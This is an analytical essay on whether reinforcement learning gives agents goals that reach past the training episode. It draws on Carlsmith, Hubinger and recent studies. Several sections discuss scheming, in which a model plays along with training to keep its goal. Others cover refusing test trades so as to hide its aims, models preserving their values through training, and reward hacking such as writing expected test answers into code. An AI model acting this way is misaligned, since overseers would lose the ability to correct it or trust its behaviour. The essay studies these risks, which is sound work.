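Mallen suggests that algorithms with a trained estimate of future reward might also favour sabotage of attempts at similar tasks, since more failures would lower the estimate that later responses are compared with. The earlier argument about inherited luck gives some reason to doubt this. A lower estimate raises the weight of every later action by the same amount, so on average it doesn't favour any of them. The algorithm would favour sabotage only if it compared the sabotaging response itself with the lowered estimate.

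### Evidence from language models

No published experiment appears to have tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model to give up reward in one episode for reward in a later one when training is supposed to ignore the later reward. The closest work from 2025 and 2026, such as LaMer, is mostly meant to make models look further ahead.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) also uses several episodes of one task. The environment resets each time, but the model keeps the full record of its earlier attempts in context and can learn from them. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses a simulated purchasing desk where the agent has to consider customer retention, supplier reliability and the money available for stock. Both studies concern abilities that designers want a model to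 have. They leave open whether a model would learn to invest in later episodes when its designers had tried to prevent that.

The derivation for REINFORCE suggests that in a standard setup, where each task has its own reward, siblings start from the same state and there is no outer loop, the average update gives a model no credit for helping with the next task. But a language model also has habits from its earlier training. It may have learned from human text that cooperating is good or that programmers should leave useful notes, and it could then help later episodes even though reinforcement learning never rewarded it for that.

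Researchers could separate these causes by training a coding model on a series of tasks in which it can give up a little of its own reward to leave a useful script for the next task. In one version the script would remain on the machine, and in the other the software would delete it between tasks. If the model learned to leave more scripts only when they survived, training would be favouring reward in later episodes. Researchers could then repeat the comparison with a developer who keeps the best of several copies after a long series of tasks, to measure how much this outer loop adds to the effect.

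## Goals that stop at the episode without mentioning it

A coding model that leaves no scripts for the next task may not care about anything after the current one, or it may care but not have noticed that a script would help. To tell these apart, we first need to know what it means for a goal to stop at the end of an episode.

Carlsmith calls a goal "within-episode" if, in practice, an agent with that goal doesn't care what its actions cause after the incentivized episode is over. The goal need not refer to episodes, or even to minutes and hours, so an agent can have one without any idea that its experience comes in episodes. There are at least four things that could keep an agent from acting for the sake of later events:

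- **Pointing:** the agent wants coins, or reward, "on this episode".
- **Content:** it wants its answer to have a property that later events can't change, such as honesty.
- **A learned budget:** it wants to finish its task within 100 clicks, because training always stopped there.
- **Ignorance:** it wants coins and doesn't know that anything happens after the ten minutes.

All four can produce the same behaviour in training, but they can produce different behaviour when the agent learns something new or moves to a different environment.

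### Honest answers and solved problems

Carlsmith gives honesty as an example. A model may have the goal of answering a user honestly, but no goal about what the answer later causes. Suppose a user asks whether a bridge is safe, and the model says yes because it believes so. If the bridge falls a year later, the answer was wrong but still honest, since honesty depends on what the model believed when it answered. Nothing the model does afterwards can make the answer more honest, so the goal gives it no reason to influence the future, however long the episode lasts.

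A small change to a goal can remove its time limit. A model that wants its forecast of a share price to be correct could try to make the forecast come true by persuading people to buy. A model that wants to give as many honest answers as possible might tell one lie if that kept it in service to give a thousand more honest answers. A model that cares only about whether its current answer is honest would have no reason to tell that lie.

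"Solve the maths problem I've been given" may extend past the episode, though it looks just as local because it concerns a single problem. A model with five minutes to work on the problem may still care whether anyone solves it afterwards. Carlsmith imagines such a model spending its time on an impassioned letter asking the world to solve the problem within the next century, because it calculates that the letter makes an eventual solution more likely than working on the problem now would.

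Suppose the model has a 2% chance of solving a very hard problem in five minutes. If it fails, there is a 60% chance that somebody solves the problem later. If it spends the five minutes writing a letter instead, that chance rises to 65%. Working on the problem gives a total chance of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.60, or about 61%, so the letter is the better plan for getting the problem solved eventually. Training scores only what happens in the five minutes, so it rewards working on the problem. On an easier problem, which the model can solve 90% of the time, working gives a total of 96%, so it is better than writing a letter. If training contains only easier problems, a model whose goal is to have the problem solved eventually will behave just like one whose goal is to have it solved in five minutes.

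Carlsmith also distinguishes wanting the problem solved from wanting to solve it oneself. A letter wouldn't help a model that wants to find the solution itself. But that model could still want to keep running after its five minutes, so its goal isn't within-episode either.

### What "this episode" refers to

A goal such as "coins in this episode" stops at the end of the episode only if the agent correctly identifies which stretch of time "this episode" covers. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, warns that researchers studying agents' memory often confuse episodes with sessions, so that "long-term" sometimes means beyond the episode and sometimes beyond the session. A model that learned the word "episode" from such writing could make the same mistake. If it does five separately scored tasks for one user and takes all five to be "this episode", it will care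 about its reward on the fifth task while doing the first.

The agent also needs information about its own situation. Carlsmith calls this "self-locating" information and distinguishes it from general information about the world. A model may have learned a lot about how companies train chatbots without learning that its own episode ends when a grader scores the current reply.

Philosophers call words such as "this", "now" and "I" indexicals. Two classic papers from 1979, John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* and David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, examine beliefs and desires that depend on them. An indexical refers to different things in different situations, so a goal that contains one gives different copies of an agent different targets.

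Suppose ten copies of the coin-collecting agent run at once in ten rooms, and each wants coins "in this episode". The copy in room 3 wants coins in room 3 and the copy in room 4 wants coins in room 4. If the first could give up one coin so that the second gained ten, it would refuse, even though their goals are the same word for word. After a reset, the copy in room 3 would no longer care about the coins it had just collected. A goal without indexicals, such as "coins in room 3 on Tuesday", would give all ten copies the same target. (A model could also use "I" for every copy at once, which would change how the copies treat each other.)

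### A budget of clicks

Carlsmith suggests that a personal assistant might learn from training that it has to finish each task within 100 clicks or keystrokes. Reinforcement learning can teach agents to keep to budgets. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes a single agent that learned to work within stated budgets of steps, tokens or API calls (requests to other software). The better-trained versions also did well with budget sizes they had not seen in training. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains an agent on a budget of web searches.

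In both cases the agent receives a running count of what remains. Judging a budget without that count is a separate skill from doing the task well. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five leading agents in four environments and found a correlation of only about 0.35 between an agent's strength and its awareness of its budget.

A budget for acting also differs from a limit on what the agent cares about. The search agent's rule limits how many searches it can make, but doesn't cover what happens after it answers. The model that writes to the world about its maths problem also keeps to its five minutes. An assistant could stay within its limit of 100 clicks and use the last one to schedule a message for next year. The budget limits the goal only if the agent doesn't care about results that arrive after the last click.

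### Model time and calendar time

Even if the agent's concern does stop at the hundredth click, a hundred clicks may not always take the same amount of time. Carlsmith uses "model time" for time measured in units natural to the model's computing environment, such as simulation steps, tokens and forward passes (a forward pass is one run of the network, which in most language models produces one token). Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode in calendar time, which is what ordinary clocks and calendars measure. The two can diverge if training pauses, a simulation changes speed or a user takes a long time to reply.

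Suppose an assistant learns to book meetings in a simulated office that responds to each click in two seconds. After 100 clicks, or 200 seconds, the designer counts the bookings and updates the model. The assistant comes to want as many bookings as it can get within 100 clicks. In the simulated office, this is a within-episode goal.

The company then puts the assistant to work in a real office, where each click sends a message and the reply takes a day, so the budget of 100 clicks now lasts 100 days. The company keeps training the assistant. At the end of each week, it scores that week's bookings, updates the model on that week's actions and never revisits them. The assistant can either ask people for meetings one at a time and get one booking a day, or spend ten days getting access to everyone's calendar and then make two bookings a day.

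| Plan | Bookings after 7 clicks (one week) | Bookings after 100 clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one person at a time | 7 | 100 |
| Obtain access first | 0 | 180 |

The assistant prefers to obtain access first, because 180 bookings are better than 100. The update after the first week favours asking one person at a time. The assistant still has the goal it learned in the simulated office, but that goal now extends 93 days past the first update, which makes it a beyond-episode goal. Further weekly updates might eventually shorten the goal's horizon, but there would be none if the company had stopped training the assistant before releasing it.

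A faster environment would instead shorten the goal in calendar time. Carlsmith still thinks that uncertainty about model time makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if it stays within some stretch of calendar time. That seems right for budgets, but the environment's speed doesn't matter if a model's only goal is for its current answer to be honest.

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) proposes that language models treat tokens as units of time and infer how much real time has passed from the length and order of the text. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) compared turn limits with real-time limits by having two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model that then powered ChatGPT, negotiate the terms of a job. With a limit of five to nine turns, the copies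 reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations. With a limit of four to six minutes, which they were told only at the start, they reached a deal in 4%. This rose to 32% when each message also included the time remaining.

The simulation timed each message as if it were spoken at 150 words per minute. The copies knew this, so they could have estimated the time from the number of words, but they mostly failed to act on that knowledge. Sehgal and colleagues caution that losing track of time may not be the whole explanation, since in some later tests a verbal cue of urgency helped more than a countdown.

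Newer agents can do much better with a clock, but they vary widely. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on tasks for a set time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable about twice as long.

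The researchers also asked agents how long their finished runs had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see the full record, and by a factor of 5.38 after the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues. Removing the cues raised the factor to about 2.6 for Astra and Fable. These agents evidently rely on written evidence of the time. An agent like Astra could probably keep to a calendar limit if it had a clock, but that skill wouldn't show that its goals stop at the limit.

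Agents can also overlook the time that passes while they wait. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they often ignored the real time between messages when deciding whether to use a tool. In the real office, an assistant with this weakness might rely on a calendar it read 30 clicks ago, even though it is now a month out of date. The assistant could pursue a goal for 100 days without ever considering a plan that long.

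### When the agent knows of nothing later

An agent that wants coins over all time but believes the world ends after ten minutes acts like one that wants coins only for those ten minutes. Carlsmith still counts its goal as beyond-episode, even if the agent learned the goal before it knew that other episodes existed. The agent's beliefs limit only what it does, so once it learns that a mine will produce coins after the ten minutes, it has a reason to dig the mine.

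An agent may also have no settled attitude to later coins, because the question never came up in training. Learning about the mine could then lead it to care about later coins or to ignore them, and we couldn't tell which from its earlier behaviour.

Designers can't count on keeping a capable model ignorant. Carlsmith expects advanced models to absorb a huge amount of information about the world and to infer much of what their designers leave out. Models also need some of this information to do their jobs. An assistant that schedules appointments has to know the date, and can easily infer from it that its actions will have effects next week.

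### Offering a trade

One way to tell these goals apart is to offer the agent a trade of reward now for results later. Carlsmith would like to see experiments that test whether a model will give up gold coins now for more later. The model would need enough sense of time and ability to plan to consider the trade.

Researchers call such decisions intertemporal choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) writes the value of an option as

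V = λ(t) × r

where r is the reward, t is the delay and λ(t) is the weight the agent gives to a reward after that delay. Suppose an agent near the start of a ten-minute episode can have 5 coins now or 50 coins in twenty minutes. If coins now have a weight of 1, the agent will wait only if coins in twenty minutes have a weight above 0.1.

An agent that wants coins only in this episode gives no weight to coins that arrive after it ends, so no number of them will persuade it. A very impatient agent can look the same if the offer is small. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, 50 coins that arrive 1,000 steps later are worth about 0.002 coins now, so the agent refuses them, but it would accept 120,000. To tell the two agents apart, a tester has to vary the size of the offer. Varying the delay in clicks and in days separately would also show which unit the agent counts.

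The agents discussed above should respond as follows to an offer of 50 coins after the episode for 5 coins now:

| What the agent wants | Response |
|---|---|
| Coins in this episode | Refuses, and would refuse any larger offer |
| Coins within 100 clicks | Accepts if the later coins arrive by the hundredth click |
| Coins over all time, with no idea that anything comes later | Accepts once it understands the offer |
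| Coins over all time, with an understanding of its training | May accept or refuse |
| An honest answer now | Has no interest in coins, and would refuse to tell one lie now for a hundred honest answers later |

Ordinary training may never include such a trade. Designers often wipe the environment between episodes to keep tasks from interfering with each other, and this also removes anything an agent might have left for later. A model that works on maths problems in a sealed environment has no way to send a letter. As in the coin world without mines, the update then has no reason to favour one of these goals over another. A designer who wants to see the difference has to build an environment where coins outlast the episode and make the agent believe that they do. (The designer can then also train against accepting the trade.)

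The agent's answer still needs interpretation, since an agent might accept because it thinks it has nothing to lose. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes OpenAI agents that risked failing their own tasks to help other agents. Several of them thought their own score was already lost, and one backed out to protect its task. A LessWrong post, *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, suggests that OpenAI had trained the agents on rewards shared by a group. A commenter replies that training agents to follow instructions in their environment could be enough. Under either explanation, an agent could give up its own reward without caring about later episodes.

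A refusal is hard to interpret if the agent has situational awareness. Carlsmith points out that an agent that wants coins over all time may turn the trade down because it knows training would penalize accepting. Suppose it expects to collect 1,000 coins after training if it still has its present goal by then. Accepting gains it 45 coins. If accepting also lowers the chance that its goal survives training by 5 percentage points, it loses 50 coins on average. So it refuses, just as an agent that wanted only ten minutes' worth of coins would.

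The test is more informative before the agent understands its training, because the agent then has no such reason to hide what it wants. Carlsmith notes that even an agent that knows it is in training might accept if it has not yet begun to aim at reward for strategic reasons. A tester who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the agent has begun to do so.

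## Why trained goals might or might not outlast the episode

An agent that gives up 5 coins now for 50 coins after the episode wants something that had no effect on its training. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways it could have come to want this. It may have developed the longer goal for reasons unrelated to gaming its training, for example because a goal without a time limit was easier to learn. Or training may have lengthened the goal because an agent with long-term aims has a reason to play along, and so earns more reward. In most accounts of how schemers arise, the longer goal comes first and the gaming follows from it. (An outer loop can also favour agents that invest in later episodes, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma.)

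### Goals without a time limit

Carlsmith's basic argument for longer goals is that goals don't come with time limits by default. For example, the instruction "Solve this maths problem" does not include "within five minutes". Making a model indifferent to everything after a certain moment takes extra work, and designers may not know how to do it. He compares such a model to people who give the future less weight only where they can't predict or affect it.

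An agent with a separate planner shows how a goal can have no time limit. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a paper on how AI systems might acquire harmful goals, describes PlaNet, which learns one model of how its actions change the world and another of how much reward each state brings. At every step, its planner generates many sequences of actions, predicts the total reward from each, and refines the plan towards the best ones. Each plan covers a fixed number of steps.

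Suppose an agent of this kind learns to collect coins in ten-minute runs. If its reward model has no information about the time, it will predict one point for a coin in the eleventh minute, just as it does for a coin in the third. A designer could extend the planning window from one minute to an hour, and the agent would start planning to collect coins after the usual reset, without learning anything new about reward. The only time limit was in the planner's settings. A network that plans internally, as a language model may, has no such setting to inspect.

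The same paper describes an experiment in which a goal had no limit on quantity. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening boxes, each of which required a key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was worth collecting and the agents could not learn when to stop. In tests with more keys than boxes, they kept collecting keys they could not use.

A trained goal could lack a time limit in the same way if the limit makes no difference to reward. But some time limits do affect reward. The hopping robots that could see the remaining time learned to throw themselves forward just before the end, so training had clearly taught them something about when the episode would stop. And the goal of giving an honest answer needs no time limit. The default argument works best for goals about lasting changes in the world, in training where the time limit rarely affects reward.

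### Whether an unlimited goal is simpler

An agent rewarded every evening for the stamps it collected that day might learn to want as many stamps as possible, or as many as possible before midnight. The first goal is simpler to state because it has no time limit. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* suggests that training may favour goals with fewer restrictions because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. Its example is that "follow instructions" is a simpler goal than following them only up to a particular time step.

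Theorists often represent this tendency by giving each possible solution an initial weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of its description in bits. If "before midnight" takes 5 extra bits, the goal without it starts with 2⁵ = 32 times the weight. That ratio would stay the same if both goals earned equal rewards. But if the agent with the unlimited goal sometimes gave up stamps today for more tomorrow, and each such trade halved the relative weight of its goal, five trades would cancel the advantage.

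We don't know how many bits a time limit takes, because networks don't store goals as English sentences. *Value systematization*, an essay on how an AI's values might become more coherent, argues that a value's simplicity depends on the concepts the agent already uses to predict the world. For an agent that receives a countdown as an input, "until the countdown ends" may add very little to the goal's complexity. An agent that has only dealt with ten-minute runs may have no concept of next week, and would need one before it could plan for stamps then.

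The saving may also be small compared with the other demands of scheming. Carlsmith points out that a model needs detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward whether or not it is scheming. A simpler final goal therefore saves only on the resources needed to direct the model's motivation at one concept rather than another. He guesses that a schemer's extra reasoning uses substantially more resources than that.

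Simplicity can even make goals narrower, a process that *Value systematization* calls value concretization. In its example, an AI that values acquiring resources is trained further in a setting where money is the only resource. Valuing money then earns just as much reward as valuing resources in general, and if it is the simpler value, the broader one may disappear. In the same way, a general wish for stamps could narrow to the kind of stamp, and perhaps the period of time, that training involves.

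### Supervisors and human text

Supervisors can bring the distant future into training even when every reward arrives at once. Suppose a supervisor gives each action a score M(s, a) for its expected long-term value, and the algorithm uses a discount factor of 0. These scores favour the same actions as ordinary training with a discount factor γ and the reward

R = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. This is the Q-learning target, rearranged. In Murphy's row of three squares, a supervisor could score the three steps towards the exit at 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the formula turns these into rewards of 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, then 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, and finally 1, which are the rewards of the original task. Training that never credits an action with later reward can therefore favour exactly the same behaviour as training that does,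 including behaviour that requires planning.

An agent that scores well by forecasting the long-term results of its actions could develop a longer-term goal, because the update strengthens that way of choosing. But as in the example of the supervisor who rewarded expected profit, the agent could do at least as well by forecasting the score instead. It might therefore learn to think about the distant future while still caring about nothing later than the score.

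A language model may have long-term aims to draw on before it receives any reward, because it learned from text by people who save for retirement or campaign for laws that will take decades to pass. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites evidence that language models represent the goals of the people whose writing they imitate, and mentions cases of models adopting goal-directed personas. If a user asks a model to run a shop as its founder would, the model may make choices that benefit the shop five years later, because founders make such choices. Scoring each decision immediately won't necessarily discourage this if the decisions look sensible to the grader.

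A persona learned by imitation may not last, though. The same model can write as a founder in one conversation and as a day trader in the next, and plenty of human writing is about aims that last only a few hours. Imitation therefore gives the model many short-term aims as well as long-term ones that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

### Habits instead of goals

These arguments all assume that training gives the agent a goal. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that it might not, at least in the usual sense. He argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that the agent need not come to aim at reward. When the coin-collecting agent steps towards a coin and earns a point, the update strengthens something like "if there is a coin ahead, step forward". After many updates the agent may have thousands of such habits, each with its own trigger, and no overall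 aim of getting coins.

If so, there may be no single goal whose time limit we could look for. The agent's habits would continue into the eleventh minute if coins were still in view, but it would not dig a mine to get later coins unless digging had earned it reward before. So an agent that keeps doing the same thing after the episode ends needn't have a goal that extends beyond the episode.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum, describes a dispute between Turner and the writer gwern, who holds that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms produce agents that optimize for reward. The clearest case is a planning agent, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves, scores the final positions by who has won, and so chooses moves that lead to what earns it reward. Turner's argument mainly concerned methods such as REINFORCE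 and PPO, which have no built-in planner.

A network trained by those methods might still learn to plan. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites evidence of planning in networks that have no separate planner, including on problems harder than those in training. In one simulated car race, networks trained only on reward also learned to predict the results of their actions. The paper predicts that such planning will become much more extensive, because it makes good use of limited data. That seems likely for agents that work for hours on unfamiliar tasks, since they can't have learned a habit for every situation.

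Even so, Turner's point applies in part. A model could plan carefully to pass the tests when it writes code and to explain clearly when it answers a student, without one overall goal behind both. Each goal could have its own time limit, or none.

### From habits to a lasting aim

A collection of habits could later turn into a long-term goal. Carlsmith describes an agent that begins with vague impulses to get coins, which are enough for it to do well for much of training. It then reflects on these impulses and decides that it really wants as many coins as possible over all time, without ever having had a ten-minute goal that training could extend.

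*Value systematization* describes a more general version of this process, in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, an AI that values curiosity and access to more tools might come to see both as ways of gaining power over the world. The essay describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism (preserving the agent's existing values). The more weight an agent gives conservatism, the less its values will merge.

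The essay also gives a reason to expect less merging in AIs than in people. Human brains have tighter limits on size and data, so people have more to gain from simplifying. Even people simplify unevenly, often looking for general principles behind their moral views but rarely trying to systematize their taste in food. An agent could likewise leave its drives as they are and act on the stronger one whenever they conflict.

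If an agent's drives do merge, the resulting goal needn't extend further in time. An agent with habits of grabbing nearby coins and hurrying as the clock runs down might end up with the goal "do well in each ten-minute run", which is also fairly simple. Carlsmith makes a similar point about drives that mostly concern what happens within the episode, and notes that reflective people often choose short-term goals.

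Reflection could also happen after training, when no update would penalize the result. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that motives that start out selfish and unambitious could develop into coordinated, long-term ones while a model is in use. For instance, copies of the model might influence one another through shared text. If this is right, a test of the model's goals at the end of training could be accurate when it is run but soon out of date.

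People are the usual example of reflection leading to long-term aims. Evolution gave humans a messy mix of drives, and some people, after thinking about ethics, conclude that the very distant future matters most. Others extend an inherited drive with less philosophical reflection. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives the example of approval. Humans evolved to seek it from those around them, and some now seek it from later generations.

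The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks, because natural selection favours genes that leave descendants over many generations and so could directly favour people who looked after their grandchildren. Only concern for a much more distant future resembles a beyond-episode goal, and far fewer people organize their lives around that. Carlsmith, too, is wary of drawing conclusions about AI from this example. Some people are little inclined to reflect systematically, and such reflection doesn't seem necessary for doing other human-level thinking well.

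*Two notions of a goal* adds that humans are born with very few specific targets and learn most of them from feedback during their lives. Gradient descent adjusts the same network that later makes the plans, so training may be more like a person's upbringing than like evolution. Upbringing can also lead to longer-term aims. *Value systematization* gives the example of a childhood desire to win games that grows into a desire for large-scale achievements.

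### What a longer goal costs in training

An agent whose goal has no time limit loses reward whenever it sacrifices results in the current episode for later ones. The loss can be too small to matter, as with the agent that lost an average of 0.05 coins per run to its occasional mine.

Designers can make the loss much easier to detect through adversarial training, which deliberately includes situations that expose a fault. Carlsmith suggests giving the agent chances to trade coins in this episode for more coins over all time, then training it not to accept. Suppose the designer puts a half-dug mine in every second run, and the agent gives up 5 coins each time to finish it. The average loss is now 2.5 coins per run, fifty times as large as before.

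After enough of these updates the agent will stop finishing mines, but it may have learned only to leave mines alone, so the designer needs to vary the trades it is offered. Some runs might include seeds that grow into coins overnight, and others a borrower who repays double the next day. It would also help to keep one kind of trade out of training and use it as a test. If the agent turns down that trade too, it is more likely to have learned a shorter-term goal than to have learned a long list of things to avoid.

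A goal that extends beyond the episode may reduce an agent's reward even if nobody offers it a trade. An agent that wants coins over all time might spend some of its ten-minute episode looking for ways to get coins later. If this takes 2% of its time, it will collect about 59 coins, while an otherwise identical agent whose goal ends with the episode collects 60. Carlsmith sees this wasted effort as a reason for optimism that training can remove such goals. However, an agent that never finds anything useful to do about later coins could stop looking. Keeping to a deadline can also take effort, since the agent has to keep track of time.

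Adversarial training works best before the agent has situational awareness, because an agent that protects its goal by turning down the trade leaves no behavior to penalize. A long-term goal can also form after the agent becomes situationally aware. Carlsmith imagines a scientific AI that already understands its training but doesn't game it. Its goals keep changing until it wants to understand as much of the universe as it can, and it then realizes that playing along with training would serve this goal.

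Designers of language models may have very little time before situational awareness develops. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* notes that models trained on internet text can already describe deep learning at length. A model may therefore understand how the training works before its first reinforcement-learning update, even if it hasn't yet applied that knowledge to itself. Carlsmith thinks adversarial training could still help after a model understands the process but before it starts to game it.

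### Lengthening a goal so that the agent plays along

In the cases described so far, training at most fails to remove a goal that extends beyond the episode and arose for some other reason. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022) that training could also create such a goal. Deceptive alignment is another common name for what Carlsmith calls scheming.

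In Hubinger's account, a model first learns rough stand-ins for what its designers want, such as getting gold coins. It also learns about the world, and eventually about its own training. By then it understands what the designers want much better than its goals reflect, so it would earn more reward if it acted on that understanding. One change that would make it do so is caring about gold coins forever instead of only in the next episode. It would then see that surviving training with its goal intact would get it more coins in the long run, and would use everything it knows to score well now.

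Gradient descent could instead make the model care directly about whatever its designers want. Hubinger thinks this is harder, and compares such a model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. The duckling usually follows its mother, but it follows a human if it saw one first, and every such mistake lowers reward until further updates correct it. A model that only pretends to share its designers' goal doesn't need these corrections, because it follows the real mother as soon as it learns that training rewards doing so.

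In a comment on the talk, Robert Kirk doubts that lengthening a goal is such a simple change. The model has to be able to plan for the long term, and some learned goals are tied to a particular time. For example, a model may have learned to start finishing its work near the end of a task, and it isn't obvious what the long-term version of that would be. Kirk also points out that a model can't pursue what training rewards as a means to another goal unless it represents what training rewards. If it does, making what training rewards the model's final goal should be about as easy as making the model pursue it as a means. This seems to remove much of the advantage Hubinger claims for the longer goal.

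Carlsmith raises a further difficulty. Gradient descent changes a network in tiny steps, each of which follows the local slope of the reward. It can't compare the present model with a completely redesigned one. Take a model that should be helping with science but has learned to follow its own curiosity within each five-minute task. It understands its training but doesn't aim at reward. With invented figures for the rewards, a longer horizon might have these effects:

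| How far ahead the model cares | What it does in training | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Follows its curiosity | 0.70 |
| 1 hour | Follows its curiosity and makes notes for later | 0.69 |
| 1 month, with five months of training left | Follows its curiosity and makes notes for later | 0.69 |
| 10 years | Does what training rewards, so that it can follow its curiosity freely afterwards | 0.95 |

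A model whose goal extends only a month ahead gains nothing by strategically complying with training, because it will still be in training when the month is over. A model with a ten-year goal gets far more reward, but small changes towards that goal get slightly less reward than the starting point, so gradient descent doesn't make them.

Training may fail to lengthen a model's horizon even when a longer horizon would slightly increase its reward. Suppose the model plays along with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x rises with its horizon, and playing along adds 0.25 to its reward. Ignoring the cost of the notes, raising x always increases the expected reward. But at x = −10, the expected reward rises by only about 0.00001 per unit of x, compared with 0.0625 at x = 0. The other effects of each update could easily outweigh such a small one.

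Carlsmith imagines a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny change to the strengths of his synapses seems likely to make him devoted to the distant future. Much more than one goal might have to change, because his skills and habits have developed around the life he has. A model whose goals and abilities are similarly entangled would be hard to turn into a schemer step by step.

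But Carlsmith doesn't consider this conclusive. Intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable. For example, people have wrongly argued that eyes could not have evolved. A large network has billions of parameters, and changing some combination of them might offer a path we wouldn't think of.

The steps are much easier if the model already has a long-term drive. Suppose such a drive controls a share w of the model's decisions, and the model plays along with training in those decisions. The average reward is then 0.70 + 0.25w, so every increase in w raises the reward, however small w is to begin with. Training could strengthen the drive until it controls nearly every decision. Carlsmith would probably still class the resulting goal as independent of training-gaming, because the drive first arose for other reasons. Strengthening an existing drive seems the more plausible way for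 training to promote a long-term goal, so a weak drive left over from human text or from reflection could matter later.

If gradient descent could find any goal that made a model aim for high reward, the goal wouldn't have to be dangerous. In Carlsmith's example, a model might want its developers to get raises and aim for high reward because good results would help them do so. That is an odd goal for a model to have, but such a search could produce it.

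In a comment on his talk, Hubinger estimated a roughly 90% chance that reinforcement learning in complex environments would produce schemers if developers kept scaling it up without limit, though he asked readers not to take the number too seriously. Carlsmith's estimate is about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human, has goals and situational awareness, and was trained with standard methods on varied, long tasks. He thinks shorter tasks, or more adversarial training before the model becomes situationally aware, could lower the risk.

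### Evidence from recent models

The most direct experiment would be to train copies of one model on tasks of different lengths, then compare how much each copy would give up for results after the episode. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Ordinary training records can't replace such an experiment because, as *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out, context-dependent habits, reward-seeking and almost arbitrary long-term goals can all lead to behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concedes that the selection model leaves out how reflection changes an AI's motives.

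*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* measures a related preference, how language models choose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. Researchers usually describe such choices in humans with the formula V = r/(1 + kt), where V is the present value of a reward r delayed by t days, and a larger k means more impatience. Human participants had a k of about 0.013, which makes $100 in 100 days worth about $43 now. The language models had a k below 0.005. At k = 0.004, the same $100 is worth about $71 now.

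The models' choices were therefore several times more patient than people's, but they were unstable. The researchers offered Qwen3-4B, a small open model, $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and told it to judge the result at a deadline between one and five years away. Only the six-month option could pay out in time, yet the model chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested this way, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

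A model's patient answers to a questionnaire could come from financial advice in its training text. The study also did not vary the length of the training tasks, so it does not measure how far a goal extends after training on short episodes. Still, the inconsistency suggests that a small model may not have one settled attitude to the future.

In the same study, the researchers added a fixed pattern to Qwen's internal activity at one layer, which raised the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. Because shifting the model's activity in one direction made its choices more far-sighted, it is somewhat easier to imagine small internal changes gradually lengthening a goal. But the pattern had to be strong, and the text got worse when the researchers strengthened the pattern slightly further. The experiment also changed only which answers the model favoured,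 which is much less than making it plan for the distant future.

Other researchers have found that some language models act to preserve their existing values through training. This suggests that a model's concerns can extend past its next update, but it does not show that training on short episodes produced those concerns.

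## Agents that seek reward for one action, one episode or every copy

Reinforcement learning may also produce an agent that seeks reward itself. It could seek reward for its present action, for its whole episode, or for every copy of the model, and how far ahead it looks depends on which. Training may not distinguish between these aims. Redwood Research reports that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected answers to tests directly into a program. A model with any of the three aims would do this if it expected a higher score as a result.

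### Motives and selection

Alex Mallen, whose essay for Redwood Research defined an episode by shared reward, sorts motives with what he calls the behavioral selection model. It follows a chain of causes from an action to the finished model. The action brings reward, the reward determines the return, and the return determines how strongly the update reinforces the action. Reinforcement, together with the developers' choice of which model to release, then determines how much influence the motive behind the action has once people are using the model. Three kinds of motive can do very well in this process:

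- **Fitness-seekers** want that influence, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward.
- **Schemers** want something that the influence would bring them, such as power.
- **Mixtures of narrower motives**, such as wanting tests to pass and wanting code to look tidy, can add up to equally successful behaviour.

Which of the three appears depends on other things, such as which motive is simplest for the network to learn. Mallen gives one reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer needs an extra rule to seek reward only while doing so serves its longer goal. Training never uses that condition, so it may disappear and leave an agent that just seeks reward. The argument is plausible, but Mallen offers no evidence of how quickly unused reasoning disappears from a network.

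### Two actions, one score or two

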